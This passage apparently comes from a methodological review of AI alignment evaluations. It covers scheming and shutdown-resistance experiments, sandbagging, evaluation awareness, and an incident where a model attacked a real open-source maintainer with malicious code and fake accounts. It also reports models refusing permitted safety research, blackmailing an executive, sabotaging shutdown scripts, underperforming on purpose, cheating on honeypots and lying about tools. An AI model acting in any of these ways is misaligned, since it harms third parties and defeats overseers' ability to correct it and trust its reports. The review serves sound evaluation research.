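where b is a baseline for each model in each setting and cᵢ is the effect of feature Fᵢ. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The formula has no interaction terms, so it gives each feature's average effect and would miss a case like the move to Sweden.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with what people wanted, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences, although the scenarios were subtler about whether misbehaving would work than about threats.

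Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one setting, the newest Claude models almost always sent an urgent email about a purchase when the story had no conflict of goals. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which may have been a sensible response to a tense situation.

Misbehaviour was so rare in the first versions of these scenarios that the researchers rewrote them until it appeared. This practice is common, and it can make a feature look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose a team starts with a story that includes a threat, adjusts other details until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if threats have no special importance, because the team chose the other details to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their rewrites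 on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between features fairer, but the rates still come from scenarios built to produce misbehaviour.

### Would a research assistant sabotage safety research?

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, put models in the role of an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company. Each task was to monitor or change the behaviour of some AI model, and the assistant could sabotage it by doing poor work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, playing the user and making up the results of tool calls. The team built each scenario from four factors:

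- *Research motivation* is the behaviour the research is about. Safety-relevant motivations included making models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report their users to the authorities without good reason. General ones included improving a model's mathematics.
- *Research activity* is the method, such as writing training data or summarising experiments.
- *Replacement threat* is present when the model to be changed is the assistant itself and absent when it is another model.
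- *Autonomy* is whether the assistant works alone or with a user.

The main results compare five sets of scenarios. "Pressure" here means that the simulating model had instructions to look for misalignment.

| Scenario set | Motivation | Threat | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Safety | Yes | Yes |
| Safety research, no threat | Safety | No | Yes |
| General research | General | Yes | Yes |
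| General research, no pressure | General | Yes | No |
| General research, no pressure, no threat | General | No | No |

The team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5, and found no confirmed sabotage by any of them. A judge model flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false positives. Usually the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. With no sabotage in any set, the design couldn't show what would cause it.

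Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less. The research motivation was the main cause of the refusals, and removing the replacement threat did not change the overall refusal rate. In some refusals, the assistant defended the behaviour under study, for example by arguing that models should be able to report wrongdoing. In others, it objected to helping train itself or said that people should make such far-reaching changes. The early Opus 4.5 refused slightly less when allowed to reason first, sometimes because it decided that it had been overthinking the task.

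The researchers also saw two such refusals in their own work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the study's scenarios.

The team designed the safety motivations to provoke unusual behaviour, based on its experience with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5, the two models that refused most. Motivations chosen by testing them on GPT-5 might have given a different ranking.

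Under pressure to find misalignment, the simulating model also sometimes turned a harmless general research task into a troubling one. In one case, it changed a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping the pupils learn. When the team removed the pressure, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

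### Comparing the simulation with real coding sessions

Souly and colleagues checked how realistic their simulation was by comparing it with records of their institute's own work with Claude Code. The sabotage scenarios differed from those records in both tasks and surroundings, so comparing the two directly would have mixed the effects of both. The team therefore had a language model summarise the real tasks and ran those tasks again in the simulation. With the tasks matched, any remaining differences should come mostly from the surroundings, such as the simulated user and tool results.

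They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which came from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. GPT-5 didn't take part in this check. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. More convincing tool results can't fix that, and the models may have behaved well because they suspected a test.

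The team also notes that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice, or after a trigger that the tests didn't include. It adds that the scenarios cover a small part of safety research and leave out other routes to harm, such as poisoning data or sabotaging code. The absence of sabotage is therefore much stronger evidence about these scenarios than about the models' work in general.

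### Which factors raised the rate of scheming?

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *SchemeArena*, with 400 scenarios written by language models. In each one, an agent has tools, files and a harmless short-term task. The researchers could add a long-term goal such as self-preservation, pressure such as a threat of replacement, and hints about how to pursue the goal. They also varied oversight. They tested five models in seven setups, not in every combination.

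With every factor switched off, a judge model labelled 22% to 32% of runs as scheming, depending on the model tested. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rates to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference.

The effect of hints varied by model. A light hint raised the scheming rate of two Qwen models to about 99%, while OpenAI's o1 schemed in 71% of runs with a light hint and 98% with a detailed one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed less often with either kind of hint (63% and 69% of runs) than with the goal alone (76%).

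The goal has a large effect, but it is also an instruction. In one example, the system prompt tells an agent auditing a bank's security that its long-term goal is to secure lasting access and make itself hard to remove. An agent that does this is at least partly following instructions. Assigning harmless long-term goals that conflict just as much with the short-term task would show how much of the increase comes from obedience.

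Ruan and colleagues see the rates of 22% to 32% as evidence that agents can start scheming without a goal or hint. That would be the more worrying result, but it has weaker support. They kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint, so the rates describe scenarios selected for producing scheming. This selection could also exaggerate the effect of removing the goal. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since o1 and the smaller Qwen model, which weren't among the four, reacted about as strongly to the goal.

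The judge is a bigger problem. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed no cases of scheming, and its accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that people agreed were scheming) were both 83.03%. These results are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample. The check therefore provides no evidence that the judge can recognise a run without scheming, and some of the scheming it reported in runs without a goal may be false alarms.

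### Did the models resist being shut down?

One dispute shows how much a few words can matter. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Some models still sabotaged it when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

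Critics pointed out that these models had conflicting instructions, because they couldn't finish the problems after a shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research then tried four clearer prompts. Resistance fell but didn't disappear. One model, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown with the task unfinished. Warning the models that they would "never run again" made all of them resist substantially more. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's models sometimes disobeyed explicit instructions and were not safely interruptible. They left open whether the cause was a drive to survive, a habit of finishing tasks, or imitation of characters in the training data.

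Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment that ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would trigger the shutdown or, in the last version, shut down when asked.

| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
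| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions. The Google DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance. It didn't rule out a survival drive, but concluded that the test had too many confounders to provide good evidence of one.

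The new prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting the next problem, so it changed two things at once. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test, so the exact wording mattered as well as the stated priority. The prompt and the stakes may also interact, since raising the stakes increased resistance under Palisade's prompt but had no effect under Google DeepMind's.

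Commenters on the Google DeepMind post objected that a model could work out that staying on helps with almost any task and still give more weight to a direct order. Clear instructions would then hide this reasoning without removing it. This is a fair objection to the versions with a stated priority, but it applies less to the last version, which tells the model to shut down without stating a priority. Models didn't always obey a plain instruction like this while the task was unfinished, but they did once shutting down no longer conflicted with the task. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist. The results therefore fit a habit of finishing tasks better than a drive to survive.

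The same argument arose over sandbagging. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya told models that they wouldn't be deployed if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below that level in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning suggested that it took the prompt as a request to score low. When the researchers clarified what the user wanted, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3. The researchers attributed the sandbagging entirely to confusion.

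A co-author of an earlier study of o3 objected in the comments on *Why Did My Model Do That?* that researchers can nearly always find some edit that makes a behaviour disappear. The earlier study kept the prompt the same and changed only the consequence of a high score. Under several prompts without the confusing sentence, o3 still underperformed when a high score meant that it wouldn't be deployed or would lose its skills, but not when the consequence was unrelated. Gerson and Aditya withdrew their strongest wording about o3. Changing only the consequence is the better test of whether o3 was trying to avoid it, because clarifying a prompt can change several things at once.

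### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming is repeating the mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded such combinations without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that made a jumbled, repeated request for an orange.

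The first parallel is the use of anecdotes. According to a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Studies of scheming also often lack controls. Many measure models against perfect behaviour, which a model can fall short of through randomness or error. One sandbagging study did have a control group, but one group was told to answer some questions wrongly and the other to answer correctly, so the models may just have been following instructions.

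The theory is weak too, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as scheming and what counts as following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model the same kind of conflict in a harmless story. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert, learn that another is better, and waver between them. Nobody would call that dangerous. If the model wavers just as much when the conflict involves a shutdown, the story may be what makes its behaviour look alarming. They also compare models to actors, whose willingness to betray friends on stage doesn't predict what they do at home.

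A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers agreed with much of this but argued that the need for controls depends on the aim. Controls are essential for measuring propensity, since an instruction can make a model do almost anything, but they matter less in red-teaming, where the aim is to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its developer's rules". The researcher also responded to the actor comparison, arguing that if models play characters, the default assistant matters most because it is the character people usually deal with.

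The reply is right about whether the behaviour can occur. If a model blackmails someone in a contrived story, one verified run shows that its training doesn't always prevent blackmail. Saying that the model did so to avoid being replaced is a causal claim, and testing it requires running the same story without the replacement. Palisade's results show that models sometimes disable a shutdown script after being told not to, and Google DeepMind doesn't dispute this. But the results are weak evidence that the models have a survival drive.

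Claims about frequency also depend on how often such situations come up in use, which neither a demonstration nor a control group can show. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism therefore applies most strongly when people quote a figure like o3's 79 out of 100 as a general rate of resisting shutdown. That figure is the rate for one prompt, in a test that the researchers designed to look for resistance.

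## Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A scenario remains a test even when researchers change its goal, threat or instructions, and the model may recognise it as one, as models could with Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model states this in its output or only represents it internally. A score can accurately describe a model's behaviour in the test but not in use, so *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats evaluation awareness as a problem of external validity.

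### The gap between testing and use

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap that matters for a safety claim. An evaluator presents the same tasks in two kinds of context. Test-like contexts have the marks of an evaluation, such as benchmark formatting or a staged dilemma, and deployment-like contexts resemble ordinary use. If rₜ is the average rate of some behaviour in the test-like contexts and rᵤ is the rate in the deployment-like ones, the Evaluation Differential is

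ED = rₜ − rᵤ.

ED is the whole effect of the context, whether or not it comes from the model recognising a test. The definition requires the same scoring rule in both contexts, because otherwise a change of grader could look like a change in behaviour.

Each behaviour has its own ED, which can be positive or negative. For misconduct, the worrying case is a negative ED, which means the model misbehaves less in tests than in use. For a capability score, recognition can push ED above zero. This can happen on BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. That raised its score but wouldn't help an ordinary user, whose question has no answer key.

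An average score can't reveal ED. Suppose an evaluator runs half the tasks in test-like contexts and half in deployment-like ones, and reports the overall rate of safe behaviour. Model A always behaves safely in the test-like contexts and never in the others. Model B behaves safely half the time in both. Both models score 50%, but ED is 100 points for A and 0 for B. More runs would estimate the overall rate more precisely but would not reveal this difference.

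Most evaluations are in a worse position than this because they include no deployment-like contexts. Their score estimates rₜ, and by itself it is compatible with any value of rᵤ.

Vishwarupe and colleagues work through an example of how much this can matter. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and someone claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in use. Suppose other evidence puts ED at −20 points, because the model schemes less when it seems to be in a test. Then

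rᵤ = rₜ − ED = 5% − (−20 points) = 25%,

which is two and a half times the limit. The claim fails whenever ED is below −5 points, the distance from the limit to the measured rate. A safety margin that looks generous on paper can therefore disappear with a fairly small differential.

Some claims don't require an estimate of ED. If a model schemes in a test, it can scheme under those conditions, whatever ED is. If there is good reason to think that a test provokes more misconduct than ordinary use does, the measured rate is an upper bound on the rate in use. For some tests, such as contest puzzles, ED can't be estimated because nobody can construct a convincing deployment-like version.

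### Recognition, correlation and cause

Reports on evaluation awareness often switch between three quantities. For a given run, let A be 1 if the model recognises the test and Y be 1 if it misbehaves, with each 0 otherwise.

- The *recognition rate*, P(A = 1), is how often the model recognises a test.
- The *difference by recognition*, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], compares runs that happened to include recognition with runs that didn't. In practice, researchers usually sort the runs by whether the model mentions testing.
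- The *effect of recognition*, E[Y(A=1) − Y(A=0)], is how much behaviour would change if researchers set the model's belief themselves and left everything else alone.

The rate at which a model recognises tests does not measure how recognition affects its behaviour. A LessWrong post, *a framework for eval awareness*, treats whether a model recognises a test and whether it behaves as it would in deployment as separate dimensions. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in deployment, and Anthropic's published constitution for Claude includes this kind of consistency among the behaviours it wants. Recognising only one test in ten could still make the results misleading if the model behaved well in those tests because it recognised them, and would otherwise have done something terrible.

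A model can misbehave less often in runs where it mentions being tested even if recognising the test has no effect on its behaviour. Suppose that in half of 1,000 runs the model starts reasoning cautiously, and that it mentions testing in 80% of these runs and misbehaves in 5%. In the other half it is less cautious, mentions testing in 20% of runs and misbehaves in 45%. Suppose also that within each half, mentioning the test makes no difference to behaviour. Across all 1,000 runs, the model still misbehaves in only 13% of the runs that mention testing, compared with 37% of those that don't, because cautious runs are more likely to mention it.

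| | Runs that mention testing | Misbehaviour | Runs that don't | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Not cautious | 100 | 45 | 400 | 180 |
| All | 500 | 65 (13%) | 500 | 185 (37%) |

The model misbehaves in 13% of the runs where it mentions testing and 37% of the runs where it doesn't. This difference is confounded by caution, which makes the model both more likely to mention testing and less likely to misbehave, so it doesn't show that recognising the test cuts misconduct by about two thirds. If the researchers made the model mention testing in every run, it would still misbehave 25% of the time.

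Throwing out the runs that mention testing and reporting the rest is not a reliable remedy. With the same numbers, it would give 37%, although the true rate is 25% with or without recognition. Like dropping the hacking tasks that a model refused, it changes which runs the result describes.

A scenario can also be a common cause of awareness and behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares two versions of a question-answering test, one in which the model learned that a high score would block its deployment and one in which a low score would. In both, the model was told that it was in an evaluation. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version that gave the model a reason to underperform. The incentive therefore affected how much the model reasoned about being tested,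 and it could also affect the score. An analyst who pooled the two versions and sorted runs by awareness would attribute some of the incentive's effect on the score to awareness.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's best-known result on test awareness compares a model's behaviour according to whether it wrote that it was being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive was going to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test.

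All the runs used the same story, so differences between scenarios can't explain the gap. But the researchers didn't choose which runs would end in which belief, so a hidden feature of the runs could explain it. If the belief had no effect, that feature would have to be at least 8.5 times as common in the "real" runs as in the "test" runs, because the blackmail rate was about 8.5 times as high (55.1% against 6.5%). Such a large imbalance would be implausible in most studies. It is less implausible here because the verdict and the decision come out of one continuous piece of reasoning. A line of thought that leans towards restraint could lead to both "this is a test" and no blackmail. The model might also lean towards a decision first and then reach the verdict that suits it.

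The experiment shows that stated belief predicts blackmail very well in this scenario. The 49-point gap probably reflects some effect of the belief, but it is not an estimate of that effect.

Asking a model whether it is being tested also changes how often it recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios and found that most almost never mentioned testing. Removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking or situation, eliminated awareness even in capable models. The awareness a model states when the prompt asks whether it is being tested therefore can't be used to measure its awareness when the prompt doesn't ask.

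### Changing the belief

To estimate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the model's belief that it is being tested. They can add a line to the prompt, edit the model's reasoning, or alter its internal activity. Each is an exact change with a definite effect, but none changes only that belief.

OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained models to scheme less. The training worked on their tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. To find out whether awareness caused the improvement, they suppressed reasoning about being tested in some runs and introduced it in others. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing awareness increased covert behaviour and adding it reduced covert behaviour. This is much better evidence of causation than any comparison of naturally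 occurring runs with and without such reasoning. It means that the drop in covert behaviour was at least partly due to awareness, and Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the result can't by itself establish a lasting reduction in scheming.

The model may not scheme in deployment at the rate seen when its awareness of being tested is suppressed. Removing thoughts about being tested leaves many other differences between the test and deployment. The edits may also have removed related thoughts that would still occur in deployment, such as the thought that the company monitors its systems.

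More awareness doesn't always go with better behaviour either. OpenAI tracked an early version of o3 through training meant to improve its capabilities. The share of alignment evaluation runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, but in many of those evaluations the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased. This is compatible with the editing experiment, because training also changed much else about the model. It also shows that an analyst can't infer how recognition affects behaviour from a trend in recognition.

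In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem looked for patterns of internal activation that go with test awareness. They then steered models by strengthening or weakening those patterns, and monitored performance. Steering can affect even awareness that a model never expresses. But a pattern that tracks awareness might also track something else, such as suspicion or formality. Steering along random patterns of the same strength would help check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

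In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared the agents' decisions in evaluations with decisions in production (real use) that involved a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a model that behaves well only when watched.

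Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, which did not significantly change performance. Telling them the correct objective shifted performance substantially in one direction, and telling them an incorrect one shifted it substantially in the other. The gap between evaluation and production was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. This is a correlation, but together with the experiment it supports a plausible explanation. An agent that meets a locked door and thinks its persistence is being tested will try to get around the lock, while one that thinks its respect for rules is being tested will stop and ask. In ordinary work, an agent may have less reason to guess at a hidden purpose.

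A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, reported on LessWrong by peralice (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a different result. It used a *honeypot*, a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

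The test covered a single environment, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling of several changes in an earlier post. peralice calls the work very tentative and withdrew the original title, which described the model as paranoid. But a fall from 34% to 7% is hard to dismiss. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model, and the experiment suggests one reason to doubt that it is that much more honest. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had an exploitable scoring system but no deliberately planted temptation.

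### Why the experiments disagree

The line added in peralice's experiment describes what the benchmark measures, whereas OpenAI's plain statement doesn't. A model that reads "agent behaviour" can infer that it should avoid cheating. The sharp fall in Fable 5.2's cheating may therefore fit OpenAI's finding about correct objectives, rather than contradict its finding that a bare mention of evaluation had no effect. A simple way to settle this would be to run Fable 5.2 in the same honeypot with each line separately.

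How a model responds to harmful requests also seems to depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguished statements in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from statements that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote about ability than when it wrote about boundaries. These figures come from sorting runs by what the model wrote, so caution could confound them as it does in the invented example. Still, a single measure of "awareness" would combine two beliefs that go with very different behaviour.

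An average effect of zero can hide opposite changes in behaviour. Suppose a model is told only that it is being evaluated. In half the runs it guesses the objective correctly and behaves safely 20 percentage points more often, and in the other half it guesses wrongly and behaves safely 20 points less often. The average change is zero, as it was for the map-reduce scaffold, which made some models more sycophantic and others less. The "no significant change" in OpenAI's study is compatible with large shifts that cancel out, or with an effect too small for the study to detect.

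Another possible reason is that the model already believes it is being tested. If that belief reduces misconduct by 30 points but is already present in 90% of runs, an added line saying that this is a test can change the belief in only the other 10%, and average misconduct will fall by just 3 points. The same thing happens in an uplift trial that offers a model to people who mostly had one anyway. So the models that most often suspect a test can look the least affected by being told about it. Suppressing awareness is more informative for these models, because it affects the runs in which the belief was already present.

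### Two biases in the Mythos 5 investigation

In July 2026, a model's beliefs about its surroundings had consequences outside a test. UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

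Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that belief caused the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

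After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every observed run, even with the evidence from all 16 edits. When the prompt also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

This makes it unlikely that a sincere mistake about the maintainer was the main cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest *motivated reasoning*, meaning the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers routinely use such files. If this is right, the decision to attack was partly what led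 the model to conclude that it was only in a simulation. One weakness of the experiment is that an answer to a direct question may not show what the model assumes halfway through a task.

The team also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to a third party outside the scope of the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
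|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two kinds of awareness could distort these rates in opposite directions. A model that believes the targets are simulated may attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt, which would make the measured rate too high, while one that suspects a test of its alignment may hold back, making the rate too low.

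The first bias is the bigger concern for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% figure may therefore overstate how often it would carry out such attacks on the real internet, although the attacks would have broken its instructions in a simulation too.

The second bias affects the apparent progress from Mythos 5 to later Claude models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later models, which rarely or never attacked, considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

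An invented example shows how a measured attack rate can fall without any change in the model's disposition. Suppose these beliefs do affect behaviour, so that a model attacks in 30% of runs when it thinks the targets are simulated, 2% when it suspects an alignment test and 10% when it thinks neither. If these three cases make up 40%, 40% and 20% of runs, the measured rate is 14.8%. Its successor responds to each belief in the same way but suspects an alignment test in 80% of runs, with the other two cases making up 10% each. The measured rate is now 5.6%, which a developer could report as a reduction of more than half. In real use, where neither suspicion arises, both models would attack at the same 10% rate.

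AISI recommends against ignoring misconduct just because a model says that its surroundings are simulated, and the incident is a good argument for this position. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. If a model can convince itself that the real internet is a simulation, the misconduct that accompanies this belief can also happen outside simulations.

### Measuring awareness from the inside

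Most of these results depend on what models write in their reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI describes a test of whether o3 falsifies logs, in which reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between a late stage of capability training and release, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its guesses about the grader.

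*White-box* methods look for recognition in the model's internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic used one such method, natural language autoencoders, and found signs of evaluation recognition on about 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding. It found them in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. But the researchers didn't report how the models' behaviour differed when these signs were present, so we can't tell from these figures whether the scores are too high or too low.

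Anthropic has since used a measure that tries to include how recognising a test affects what the model does. It applied the measure to Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that readings of the model's internals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

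On LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with a serious effort to measure awareness but objects that its system card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is sound, because the 43% counts how often a judge thought that awareness had influenced something. Although the scoring rule mentions choices, the figure isn't an estimate of how awareness changed them. The influence could have been a kinder answer, a more careless one or a decision to check a file twice. The 43% also isn't the rate at which the model recognised tests, since transcripts in which it did so without any visible effect on its choices score 5 or less.

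On its own, a figure like this sets only wide bounds on what the misconduct rate would be without awareness. Suppose an audit finds serious misconduct in 2% of transcripts, and awareness influenced behaviour in 43% of all transcripts. If awareness prevented misconduct in all of that 43%, the rate without awareness could be as high as 45%. If awareness caused all the misconduct, the rate without it would be zero. Even if the measure detects awareness perfectly, it can't narrow this range.

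To find out whether recognising a test changes what the model does, Anthropic could repeat the same audit while suppressing the internal signs of awareness, and publish the rates of misconduct with and without them. The Fable 5.2 honeypot suggests the difference might be large for at least some kinds of cheating.

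## Can tests before release predict behaviour in use?

A test built from real conversations gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model answer instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used these answers to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates.

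The estimand is the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in the coming deployment. For one kind of misbehaviour and a new model X, it is

r(X) = E[g(X(h))], with h drawn from D(X).

Here h is a conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and X(h) is the model's reply. The grade g is 1 if the reply shows the misbehaviour and 0 if it doesn't. D(X) is the mix of conversations that people will have with X, so r(X) is a propensity whose situations are real use. D(X) doesn't exist before release. The researchers therefore replace it with D(Y), the conversations people have had with the current model Y, and estimate

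r(X → Y) = E[g(X(h))], with h drawn from D(Y).

The team picks user messages at random, keeps the conversation before each one, and generates one reply to each with the new model. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The team then finalises the grader's instructions for each kind and calculates how often each occurs. After release, it runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

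The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful text, and nine other behaviours, such as inventing tool results. It left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary chat, and a company that wants to run the model on its own network would need a different D.

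### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and the previous model's rates would also show those differences.

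Comparing the method with simpler ones is a fairer test. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so they predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

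The other baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The table compares the two for some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
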